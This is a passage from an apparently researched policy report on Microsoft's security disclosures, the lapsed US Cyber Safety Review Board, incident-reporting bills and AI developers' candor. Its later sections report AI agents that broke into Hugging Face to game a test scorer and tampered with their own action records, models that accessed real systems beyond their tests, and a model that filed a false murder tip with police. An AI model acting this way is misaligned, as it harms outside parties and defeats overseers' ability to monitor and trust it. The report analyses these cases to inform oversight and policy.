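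On the morning of Smith's testimony, ProPublica published *Whistleblower Says Microsoft Dismissed Warnings About a Security Flaw* (Dudley and Burke, 2024). Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee, said he had warned the company about a serious weakness years before Russian hackers used it in the SolarWinds operation. He said managers rejected his warnings because they feared losing government business. He recalled that colleagues agreed the problem was huge but "violently disagreed with me that we should move quickly to fix it".

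The weakness involved forged logins, as in the Storm-0558 case. Many organizations ran Microsoft's Active Directory Federation Services on their own servers to sign login messages for cloud services. An intruder who had already broken into such a server could steal its signing key and log in to the cloud as anyone in the organization. The Russian group used this method after entering networks through SolarWinds' software. Its victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile.

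Magaziner told Smith that the article contradicted his 2021 Senate testimony. According to Magaziner, Smith had testified that Microsoft's security staff learned of the flaw from a public paper in 2017, but Harris had found it a year earlier and told his superiors. Smith said he had not had time to read the article. He told another member that the hackers had first got in through SolarWinds' product, and that the weakness was in an industry standard, so the whole industry had to discuss how to deal with it.

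Smith's two points can both be true, but they don't address Harris's complaint, which was about what Microsoft knew and did not tell its customers. In its later statement to ProPublica, Microsoft did not dispute Harris's account. If Harris's dates are right, the Senate heard inaccurate testimony in 2021. Nothing in the hearing suggests that Smith knew of the warnings when he testified, and it was fair of him to ask for time to read a long article published that day.

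### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

At a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, a researcher demonstrated a way to break into SharePoint servers. Microsoft released fixes on July 8, but they were incomplete, and hackers found a way around them. The Dutch company Eye Security noticed a wave of break-ins on July 18.

Microsoft warned customers the next day, a Saturday, that its July update had only partly addressed the flaws, and explained how to protect their servers until it had a full fix. It released new fixes over the following two days. On July 22 it attributed attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group based in China. It dated the first attempts to July 7, the day before its original fixes came out.

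The attacks affected servers that customers ran themselves, and Microsoft said the version in its own cloud was safe. Eye Security counted more than 400 compromised systems. Bloomberg reported that the nuclear security agency was again among the victims. The hackers also stole the servers' cryptographic keys, which could let them back in after the owner installed the fix, so Microsoft told customers to replace the keys as well.

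The defective fix was a serious engineering failure, but Microsoft's disclosure was much better than in 2023. It admitted within 11 days that its first SharePoint fix had fallen short, and it revised the start of the attacks to an earlier date when it had better evidence. However, it had little choice about the admission, because security companies could see that up-to-date servers were being hacked and were publishing what they found. In the Storm-0558 case, nobody outside Microsoft could have discovered that there was no crash dump containing the 2016 key. The SharePoint case therefore shows that Microsoft can correct itself quickly when outsiders can see the error, but it doesn't show how the company behaves without that scrutiny.

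### Engineers in China

Microsoft's use of engineers in China was much harder for outsiders to see. ProPublica reported on July 15, 2025, that these engineers had for years helped maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers could not work on the systems directly, so US staff with security clearances, called digital escorts, entered commands for them. Some escorts lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful.

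Microsoft replied that its staff and contractors followed US government rules, that the engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it had told the government about the escorts. Three days after the article, it said that engineers in China would no longer provide technical support for the department's cloud. ProPublica later obtained a security plan that Microsoft had given the department. The plan described escorted access but did not mention that any of the people being escorted were in China.

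ProPublica found no evidence that an engineer had misused the arrangement, but the risk was real because Chinese law requires organizations and citizens to assist the country's intelligence services. Microsoft's quick reversal suggests that it could have managed without these engineers earlier.

The House Committee on Homeland Security had come close to the subject a year before, when its chairman, Mark Green, asked Smith how Microsoft kept its presence in China from becoming a way in for hackers. Smith talked about knowing the company's limits and refusing improper requests. He had also told Green that Microsoft was shrinking its engineering team there and had offered 700 or 800 people jobs elsewhere. His answers may all have been accurate, but in the hearing transcript he does not mention that engineers in China were supporting US defense systems, the fact the committee would most have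 wanted. He may not have known, but someone preparing him for hours of questions about China and government security should have known.

### The 2026 backlog

In spring 2026 Microsoft was using Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview to search its own software for flaws. Anthropic had given selected organizations early access so that they could fix weaknesses before hackers had similar tools. ProPublica obtained a recording of a mid-May meeting where Microsoft managers told engineers that the model was finding flaws faster than the company could fix them.

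In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint. Engineers were to work through those first, then about 300 moderate ones. The model had also found hundreds of critical or important flaws across popular products such as Microsoft 365 and Teams, and most were still unpatched in mid-May. One manager set a May 31 deadline because he expected the rest of the world to catch up by then.

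The industry normally fixes the worst flaws first, but AI tools can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official who advises Anthropic, said Microsoft's approach "may be underpricing risks". Microsoft answered that it had long considered such combinations and that its teams were using AI to find and fix flaws as quickly as possible. It would not say how many it had fixed since the meeting.

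The backlog is weak evidence about Microsoft's security culture since 2024. Much of the code is old, and a company that searches harder for vulnerabilities will find more of them. The whole industry also has the same problem. Microsoft (2026) counted nearly 40,000 published vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, a pace that would roughly double the annual total.

It is more revealing that Microsoft announced in its July 2026 progress report that it had fixed more than 550,000 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software, but gave no count of serious flaws still open in its own products. A total would help attackers much less than a list of the flaws would, and an organization running its own SharePoint server could use the total to decide whether to keep the server reachable from the internet.

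### Intrusions disclosed in 2026

In June 2026 Microsoft disabled more than 70 of its GitHub repositories after hackers compromised them with malware. *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (Fadilpašić, 2026) traces the incident to stolen credentials that someone had forgotten to change. Microsoft should have dealt with these credentials earlier, as it should have with the 2016 key and the old test application. The incident came two and a half years into the Secure Future Initiative.

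In October Microsoft reported a campaign by Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, against organizations that use Microsoft 365. The hackers had compromised ConnectWise, whose software IT providers use to manage their clients' systems, and then abused the credentials of applications in the clients' accounts. According to Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), they sped up the work with an AI tool called ARTEX. The group made up to 2,900 login attempts a minute and reached more than 2,250 customer tenants, according to *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026).

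By early December 2026, Microsoft did not appear to have disclosed any state intrusion into its own systems that year, which is encouraging given how much hackers' tools have improved. But another group could have got in during 2026 without Microsoft knowing yet. Storm-0558 was inside the company's network in 2021, and Microsoft found out about the stolen key two years later, when the State Department called.

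## Independent review of cyber incidents after the board was emptied

The Microsoft review was the last the Cyber Safety Review Board completed. The board had no members when hackers bypassed Microsoft's incomplete SharePoint fix in July 2025, so it could not question the company as it had about the crash dump.

### The unfinished review of Salt Typhoon

The Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members on January 20, 2025, the day President Donald Trump returned to office. The acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, signed a memo that ended all memberships on several advisory committees and cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Because the memo covered several committees, it doesn't show that the department had judged this board's work poor. The savings were probably small, since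 the members were unpaid and the board had no budget, though reviews do take a lot of staff time (Greene, 2025, *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*). Jeff Greene led the White House team that drafted the order creating the board, and later served on it.

At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telecommunications companies in the United States and elsewhere. It had started the review in 2024 and never published a report. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a government and industry group to write voluntary security practices for telecom companies. If the bill passes, the group will write its advice without the board's account of how the hackers got in.

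The review had some trouble even before the dismissals. Companies that were getting help from CISA feared that the agency would share their information with the board, which sent its recommendations to the secretary through CISA's director. Greene, who then worked at CISA, spent much of his time from late fall until January 20 assuring them that the agency would not do this. He was astonished that companies were more comfortable sharing embarrassing details with criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than with an agency whose only job was defense. He now thinks the board should not start a review until the incident is over, which suggests that this one may have started too early.

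### The argument over bringing the board back

In a letter on May 30, 2025, Democratic senators Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin asked Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem to reinstate the board immediately. They wrote that the Salt Typhoon review had been "effectively terminated" and that the country needed a root-cause analysis of every successful break-in (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025).

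The senators also credited the board with work on the SolarWinds hack, which it never reviewed. The mistake is odd because Wyden, who signed the letter, had criticized the board for not reviewing it. Cybersecurity Dive repeated the error in its report on the letter. The senators' main argument does not depend on this claim, because the Microsoft review alone shows that the board could bring out facts a company had not published.

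Representative Andrew Garbarino was more cautious. Earlier in 2025 he had asked Noem to review the board's structure before appointing anyone to it, warning that there was "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest". That was a slight overstatement, since the board had a recusal policy and three private members had recused themselves from the Microsoft review. But nobody outside the department checked how well the policy worked, and each recusal left the board with one fewer expert on that review.

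Former members have suggested ways to deal with this. Greene would let the board add temporary voting members for individual reviews, to replace expertise lost through recusals. Dmitri Alperovitch, the deputy chair for the Microsoft review, said in April 2025 that the board should be an independent body with full-time members. Full-time members would have no current employer to protect, although they might still hope to work for one of the companies later.

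Some of the doubts about giving the board subpoena power concerned members who had full-time private-sector jobs (The Washington Times, 2024), so full-time board membership would also make that power easier to accept.

The government does not need a new law to appoint members. Trump repealed other cybersecurity orders but kept the one that created the board. In February 2025 Troy Edgar, then the nominee for deputy secretary of homeland security, told senators that the department planned to bring the board back "at the right time". The department had not announced any new members when several large computer systems failed in November 2026.

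### The outages of November 2026

Within six days, Microsoft's email service failed for most of a day, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the country, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking at several large banks, and the National Security Agency's classified network went down. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that officials did not tie any of these failures to hackers, and that the country's top intelligence official told Congress the administration did not believe they were a coordinated attack.

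Microsoft wrote its own report on its outage, which began on November 12. It gave three causes:

- A fix that it had installed on its gateway servers in July contained a hidden defect.
- Traffic surged.
- Nearly 14% of capacity was already offline for an unrelated reason.

At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers stopped responding. Microsoft admitted that its load tests had missed the defect, partly because it had focused them on weaker hardware.

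This explanation was better in one respect than the crash dump post of September 2023, because Microsoft called the report preliminary. In the earlier post it wrote that its investigation "has concluded". But outsiders again cannot easily check what Microsoft published. Customers could see that their email had stopped, but they could not inspect the July fix or count the offline servers.

The other organizations also investigated themselves or said very little. The FAA worked with L3Harris, the contractor that had been installing a new router at one of the two sites the agency linked to the trouble. L3Harris knows the equipment better than almost anyone, but it has a stake in the findings. The FAA has since switched off the same function on more than 60 other routers, which suggests it had already learned something useful. The National Security Agency issued a brief statement citing routine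 maintenance.

No federal agency has published a review of the failures as a group, so it is hard to tell whether they had anything in common. Warner thought the evidence so far pointed to a rush to patch flaws that AI was exposing. That could explain some of the failures, but Microsoft traced its outage to a defect from July, and an executive said AI tools had not caused it. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, called the organizations' explanations self-serving, "while perhaps accurate", and wanted an independent board to test them. He also noted that the White House had no national cyber director and that CISA had lacked a leader since January 2025.

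The old board might not have reviewed these failures even if it had been fully staffed. Only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign it a case, and none of its three completed reviews dealt with an accidental outage. Its charter did allow it to review accidents, because it covered "significant cyber incidents", which a 2016 presidential directive defines by the harm they do. Hanson explains that an event on a network can qualify if it puts the secrecy, accuracy or availability of systems at risk and will probably do real damage to, for example, the economy or public confidence. A nationwide halt to flights seems to qualify.

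The board would not have had answers by December either. Its Microsoft review took a little over seven months from the announcement to the date on the report. At that pace, a review that started the day after the last outage would finish around the end of June 2027. The country lost less in those first weeks than some critics implied, but nobody had begun a review.

### Two bills for a new board

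Two bills in Congress would create a successor to the board. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 17, 2026. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connected the bill with the outages. The bill would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to "determine root causes" and recommend ways to prevent similar incidents. Robert Silvers, who chaired the old board, told Hanson that the bill would require such reviews by law.

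Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the other bill on September 24. It would create an independent Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that could subpoena witnesses, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The board would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, and would coordinate with the secretary of commerce.

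Markey was responding to cases in which AI models had left their test environments and broken into live systems. The day before, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency. Markey complained that the public was learning the details of such cases "piecemeal", from companies with little reason to disclose their failures.

Markey's board would review hacks led by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. It would also study near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in regulation. On that description, it could not have investigated Storm-0558 as an AI-led hack, because people carried out the intrusion with a stolen key. It would have had subpoena power, which the old board lacked, but probably no authority to use it in the Microsoft case.

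The restriction to AI may cause problems even for new cases. In the ConnectWise campaign that Microsoft reported in October 2026, a state-aligned group used an AI tool to speed up its work. A board limited to hacks led by AI agents would first have to decide how much the tool had done, and it might not know that until it had investigated. The ROOT CAUSE Act, whose title refers to a board for both cyber and AI, seems better suited to such a mixed case and to an intrusion like Storm-0558.

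Its weakness is that it would put the board inside CISA, and Greene thinks placing the old board there was perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. He would move the board's staff elsewhere, possibly to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and give the board no special access to what other agencies learn while helping victims. A board inside CISA could have the same barrier, but companies would have to believe in it, and in late 2024 many were hard to convince. DHS's own draft law, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would also have kept the board within the department.

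Under Markey's design, five-year terms would protect members only if the president could not remove them early, and the board could sit empty if nobody won Senate confirmation. CISA's long wait for a director shows that this could happen.

Markey's bill would keep the board's reviews separate from enforcement and bar it from assigning legal fault or liability. This might make companies more willing to talk, but their lawyers would still worry about how shareholders or regulators could use the facts it published. Australia goes further. Its Cyber Incident Review Board, appointed in May 2026, does not assign blame or determine responsibility for an incident, according to UNSW's *IFCyber director appointed to Cyber Incident Review Board* (2026). That rule would make it difficult to call a company's security culture "inadequate". Markey's wording seems to leave more room for such a finding, since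 a bad culture is not in itself a legal fault.

Both bills went to committee and will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Silvers said many people in cybersecurity hoped the new Congress would take up the subject.

### Which powers would have changed the Microsoft outcome?

Reformers ask for subpoena power more often than any other change. With it, the old board could have questioned the people who wrote Microsoft's September 2023 post, which would probably have helped it find out how a guess about the crash dump became a finding in the post. Greene, who advised the board's chair during the Microsoft review, supports a limited subpoena power, perhaps with approval from officials outside the board. He expects companies would cooperate more readily if they knew the board could compel them, so it would seldom need to.

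But a subpoena could not have produced a crash dump that Microsoft never found, or logs that it no longer had. Investigators needed evidence from before the theft was discovered to learn how Storm-0558 got the 2016 key. A duty to preserve records would have helped only if it had already applied in 2021, since an order in the summer of 2023 could have saved only what was left. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a bill that would make AI companies preserve forensic records for investigators, including telemetry (automatic records of how a system runs) and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Investigators of a slow theft at an AI company would also need it to have kept ordinary logs for years before anyone knew there was an incident.

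The late correction is a different problem, because the board learned of the error without a subpoena when Microsoft disclosed it in November 2023. Customers could have known that month if the board had published the fact or had been able to make Microsoft do so. Instead, the board kept asking questions in private, and Microsoft corrected the post in March 2024.

The board relied on voluntary help, so if it had published early, Microsoft might have become less forthcoming for the rest of the review, and other companies might have decided not to take part in the next one. Subpoena power would reduce this risk, since the board could still get evidence from a company it had annoyed. A proposal on the legal site Lawfare for an independent AI incident board includes both subpoena power and public findings, but a duty to publish findings does not help much with an error like Microsoft's if the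 board waits until the end of its review.

A narrower power might have been enough. The law could give a company 14 days to correct a public statement after telling investigators it is wrong, and the board would publish the correction itself if the company did not. Even if Microsoft admitted its error on November 30, 2023, customers would have had the correction by December 14, 89 days earlier than they did. The law would need an exception for facts that could help hackers who still had access, but it would not have applied here because Microsoft had blocked the key in July.

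The Salt Typhoon review ended because the government dismissed the people doing it, and none of these powers would have kept it going. To keep future reviews from ending the same way, Congress would have to protect members from dismissal during a review, or require the department to replace them and finish the work.

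## What the case implies for the candor of major AI developers

Both bills for a new review board cover AI incidents, so their sponsors evidently think AI developers need the kind of questioning Microsoft received. Like Microsoft, these developers hold secrets that foreign states want, but a stolen AI model is much harder to deal with than a stolen signing key, which may limit how far the Microsoft case can guide them.

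### Signing keys and model weights

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supply the most capable AI models to very large numbers of people and organizations. Their most valuable secrets are their model weights. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so any state that is behind in AI has a reason to steal them. Most of the evidence of such a theft would be in the developer's own logs, just as most of the evidence about the 2016 key was in Microsoft's. The comparison does not apply to developers that publish their weights.

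A stolen signing key also differs from a stolen AI model in what the victim can do after the theft. A signing key is useful only where a service accepts its signature, so Storm-0558 had to keep returning to Microsoft's systems. Microsoft could block the key and then learn from the group's failed attempts to use it. A thief who has copied a model can run it on private machines, where the developer cannot switch it off or see how it is used. The thief can also train it further to remove its refusals to help with hacking or weapons. The State Department discovered the theft of the 2016 key by noticing its use, but a stolen model might run without anyone outside the thief's organization ever seeing it.

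Model weights are easier to protect than a signing key in one respect, because they are so much larger. A private signing key takes up about two kilobytes, small enough to leak in a crash dump. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to copy over a 100-megabit connection. A developer that limits and records outgoing traffic has a fair chance of noticing the transfer, or at least of finding traces of it later, so it would have less excuse than Microsoft for not knowing how the weights got out.

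A theft of AI model weights also endangers different people. Storm-0558 used the stolen signing key to read customers' email, so those customers urgently needed a warning. Stolen weights don't give access to customers' accounts, so most customers would have nothing to change. The people in danger are those the thief later attacks with the model's help, who may never have dealt with the developer. Microsoft defended its late correction by saying that the new information gave customers nothing to act on. An AI developer could say the same after almost any theft of weights, usually truthfully, but that would not justify a delay in telling the government or the public.

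### A theft by an unknown route

Suppose an intelligence agency tells a developer that a foreign laboratory is running a copy of its best model. The developer finds that eight months ago hackers took over a contractor's account that had access to the model's weights. Its traffic logs go back only 90 days, so it has no record of the copying. Its investigators think there is a 60% chance that the thief used the contractor's account. The other possibilities are a disloyal employee, a flaw at the developer's cloud provider and a compromised software tool.

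The developer has two draft statements. One reads, "Our investigation found that the intruder used a contractor's account, which we have now secured." The other reads, "Someone has copied our model, and we do not know how. A contractor's account is the most likely route, but we have no record of the copying and are still investigating."

The first draft would reassure customers and investors, and it is more likely than not to be right about the route. But if it is wrong, the cloud provider's other clients will not look for the flaw, and nobody will look for the disloyal employee. The developer may also store its next model in the same place. Given a 40% chance that the draft is wrong, and an even chance that general security improvements close whichever other route the thief used, there is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the thief can come back for the next model. The developer could not recall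 a second stolen model, whereas Microsoft could have revoked a second stolen key.

The usual objection to admitting ignorance is valid, because the admission tells the thief that the way in may still be open. But a wrong first account also helps the thief, who already knows how the theft happened and can see that investigators are looking in the wrong place, and it misleads everyone else.

The developer doesn't have to publish everything it suspects. It could give the government all four theories with the evidence for each, and tell the public only that someone has copied the model, that it has not established how, and when it will next report. It should also secure the contractor's account at once. A 60% chance is ample reason to do that, though it doesn't justify the words "our investigation found".

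By early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared to have disclosed a state intrusion that reached its model weights. Their public record consists of other kinds of incidents, but three of the board's recommendations still apply: reporting to the government, saying what is unknown, and correcting errors promptly.

### The intrusion OpenAI did not announce

In early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum that OpenAI's employees used for confidential discussions. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker took details of how the company designed its AI technologies but did not get into the systems where it builds and stores them. Executives told staff at a company meeting in April 2023 and also informed OpenAI's directors. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024, about 15 months after the meeting.

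OpenAI's defense was that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. It also did not tell the FBI and did not consider the breach a threat to national security, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. The Times reported that executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

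The first point is a fair reason for not writing to customers. The second is weaker, because a company can rarely be sure who has broken into it. Even Microsoft was at first only moderately confident about where Storm-0558 was based. The FBI could have compared the forum breach with other intrusions it knew about. If OpenAI was wrong about the hacker, a foreign state may have had OpenAI's design notes for more than a year without the US government knowing.

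The board's recommendation might not have changed this even if it had been in place in 2023. It covers suspected attacks by foreign states, so a company that sincerely suspects someone else would not have to report the attack. A better rule for AI developers would cover any theft of important technical secrets and leave the government to work out who was responsible.

### A correction the next day

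On November 13, 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers had used Claude as customers and had not broken into Anthropic.

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and reported it publicly about two months later. It said that over the ten days after detection it banned the accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. By its account, the people who most needed to know heard much earlier than the public did.

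The next day Anthropic corrected the post. It changed its claim that the AI made "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second, and added a dated note giving the old and new wording. In its late note on the crash dump post, Microsoft never stated plainly that the original was wrong.

This correction was easy to make, though, because the error concerned the speed of the attack and no customer's safety depended on it. Anthropic did not have to admit that it had lost a secret or that it didn't know how a theft had happened. The correction is a good example of how to write one, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if the truth were embarrassing. Some security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators to help others look for the same hackers, much as Wiz had complained about Microsoft.

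### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the Microsoft intrusions, this one involved no state. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and said it had notified law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

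OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on July 19. The company found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). One day from discovery to disclosure is very fast, but OpenAI had little to gain from waiting, because Hugging Face had already gone to the authorities and might well have traced the attack.

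OpenAI (2026) labeled its first findings preliminary and then put dated updates at the top of the page. On July 28 it added that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests.

OpenAI wrote in its first post that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That fits the alert of July 19, and the post did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its own systems. But a reader could have concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the agents during the breach. In its full report of August 26, OpenAI made clear that it had not known about the breach until a week after it happened.

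The other claim was about why the agents did it. OpenAI wrote that "all evidence suggests" they were intent on solving a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and that they had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. But METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that OpenAI had asked to study the incident, found in August that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers without solving the problems properly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. They also tampered with records of their own actions.

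The difference matters to anyone deciding how far to trust such systems, because a model that alters its own records is harder to supervise than one that only copies answers. "All evidence suggests" was too strong a phrase to use the day after OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. Microsoft similarly presented a plausible explanation in its crash dump post with more confidence than the evidence supported.

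OpenAI handled the aftermath much better than Microsoft did. It gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning, and the two groups published their 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's own report. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had "initially understood" the incident mainly as a security issue, but later came to see it as a result of models turning to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend.

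OpenAI's openness had limits. It asked the outside researchers to look only at July 7 to 13, although the activity that led to the breach began in May. Its own report omits the instructions its staff gave the agents, and it did not respond when Forlini asked about this. In July, after executives at other AI companies called for more details, OpenAI promised a technical report but at first gave no timeline, according to Fortune (2026). The report came out 36 days after the first announcement.

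OpenAI said in its defense that the behavior was unintended and that models under internal testing ran without the safeguards it puts on public products. It conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response, but only "with the benefit of hindsight". That may be a fair excuse for missing any single signal, but it is a weaker one for a monitoring system that didn't alert the researchers running the test while hundreds of agents attacked another company.

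### The false murder tip

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on July 30, when it said some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

On October 9 Anthropic published a longer list of unintended actions. Some were intrusions or close to it, with Claude models exploiting software flaws on outside servers. The case that drew the most attention involved a form open to the public, so no break-in was needed. On July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages, used the form to send Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model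 Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. The tip went to spam, and no detective acted on it.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) said the complaint was about how long Anthropic took to report the incident. But Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says Anthropic found the tip in its logs only on September 28. If that date is right, 72 of the 83 days between the tip and the public report passed before the company knew about the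 tip.

The police had good reason to complain, but mostly about Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic published 11 days after it discovered the incident. A legal deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the 72 days before that.

Anthropic said it had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. This explains how the model came to send the tip, but not why the company took ten weeks to notice. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

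The tip was 12 days old when Anthropic made its July disclosure. That disclosure covered cybersecurity tests, and the tip came from a different exercise, so the company may not have looked there yet. A reader could easily have mistaken the disclosure for a full list. Anthropic, like Microsoft after January 2024, found more as it searched more widely. A company in this position can help readers by naming the kinds of tests it has not yet reviewed.

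### What state law requires

California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective January 1, 2027) require developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident". Neither law makes the theft of model weights reportable in itself. The table compares both laws with a bill in Congress.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Federal AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) |
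|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after deciding that an incident has occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | 7 days after the developer knows or reasonably believes it has occurred |
| Stolen weights | Only if death or bodily injury results | Only if death or bodily injury results | Yes, along with attempts that had a credible chance |
| New information | The developer "may" amend its report | The developer "may" amend its report | The developer must send further reports |
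| What the public sees | An annual summary without names | An annual summary without names | Nothing required |

In both states, a developer must also tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The text of the California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has another category, for harm from a "catastrophic risk", but it would not cover a theft of weights by human hackers. The harm can be more than $1 billion in lost property, and the best weights could be worth that much. However, the loss must come from an incident in which the model itself does something, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. New York uses the same definition.

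New York originally went further. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 counted the theft of weights if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no such harm had occurred, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the wording about increased risk with California's.

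The injury requirement is a poor fit for this kind of theft because the government most needs a warning before anyone uses the stolen model to hurt people. The thief can also run the copy in private, so the developer may never learn that its model contributed to a death. If the 2016 key had been a set of model weights, neither law would have required Microsoft to report the loss in June 2023, given what it knew then.

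The two laws are also weak on corrections, because they allow but do not require a developer to amend a report it learns was wrong. Both ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer publishes an honest but mistaken account of a theft and discovers the mistake a month later, the exception may still protect it while the account stays online, because the exception concerns how the developer made the statement. A court could decide that leaving a known error online amounts to making the statement again, but neither law settles this.

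New York requires large developers to register their owners and contact details with the state and to correct false information there promptly. A developer that fails to correct it can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The state would therefore have a clearer way to penalize a company for a wrong entry in that registration than for a wrong explanation of a theft, if the company first gave that explanation in good faith. The new office that will run the New York system could improve on this without another law, because it can consider additional reporting requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information".

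The Hugging Face incident might have been reportable in California. Another category in SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents altered records of their actions, but mainly to fool an automated scorer, so lawyers could argue either way. Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed a report, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The false murder tip clearly falls outside the definition.

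Securities law does little to compel candor from major AI developers. The SEC's rule on material cyber incidents did not apply to the forum breach at OpenAI in 2023 or the misuse of Anthropic's Claude in 2025, because both companies were private at the time. The rule applies to a company only once the registration of its shares or its public offering takes effect, not when it files the paperwork for an offering. For a listed AI developer, the theft of its best model weights would probably be material, since they are one of its main assets, but the rule would still not expressly require the company to disclose the root cause.

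The federal bill comes closer to what the Microsoft case calls for. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require a developer to describe any "known or suspected" method of attack, as far as it knew it at the time, and to send further reports as it learned more. The developer would also have to report serious near misses that it escaped only by luck. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, and the House referred it to committee on June 25, 2026, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would also make unauthorized access to weights reportable without proof of harm, went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Both bills face the same January deadline as the review-board bills.

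### Does scrutiny teach companies to say less?

Companies have some reason to think that candor will hurt them. OpenAI said nothing publicly about its forum breach and avoided criticism for 15 months. Anthropic disclosed a false tip that the police had not noticed and that might never have come to light, and got a public rebuke. Two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Moran and Representative Ted Lieu proposed a bill with fines of up to $20 million a day, and Lieu cited the incident as a reason for it, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A cautious lawyer at another developer could conclude that it is safer to publish as little as the law allows.

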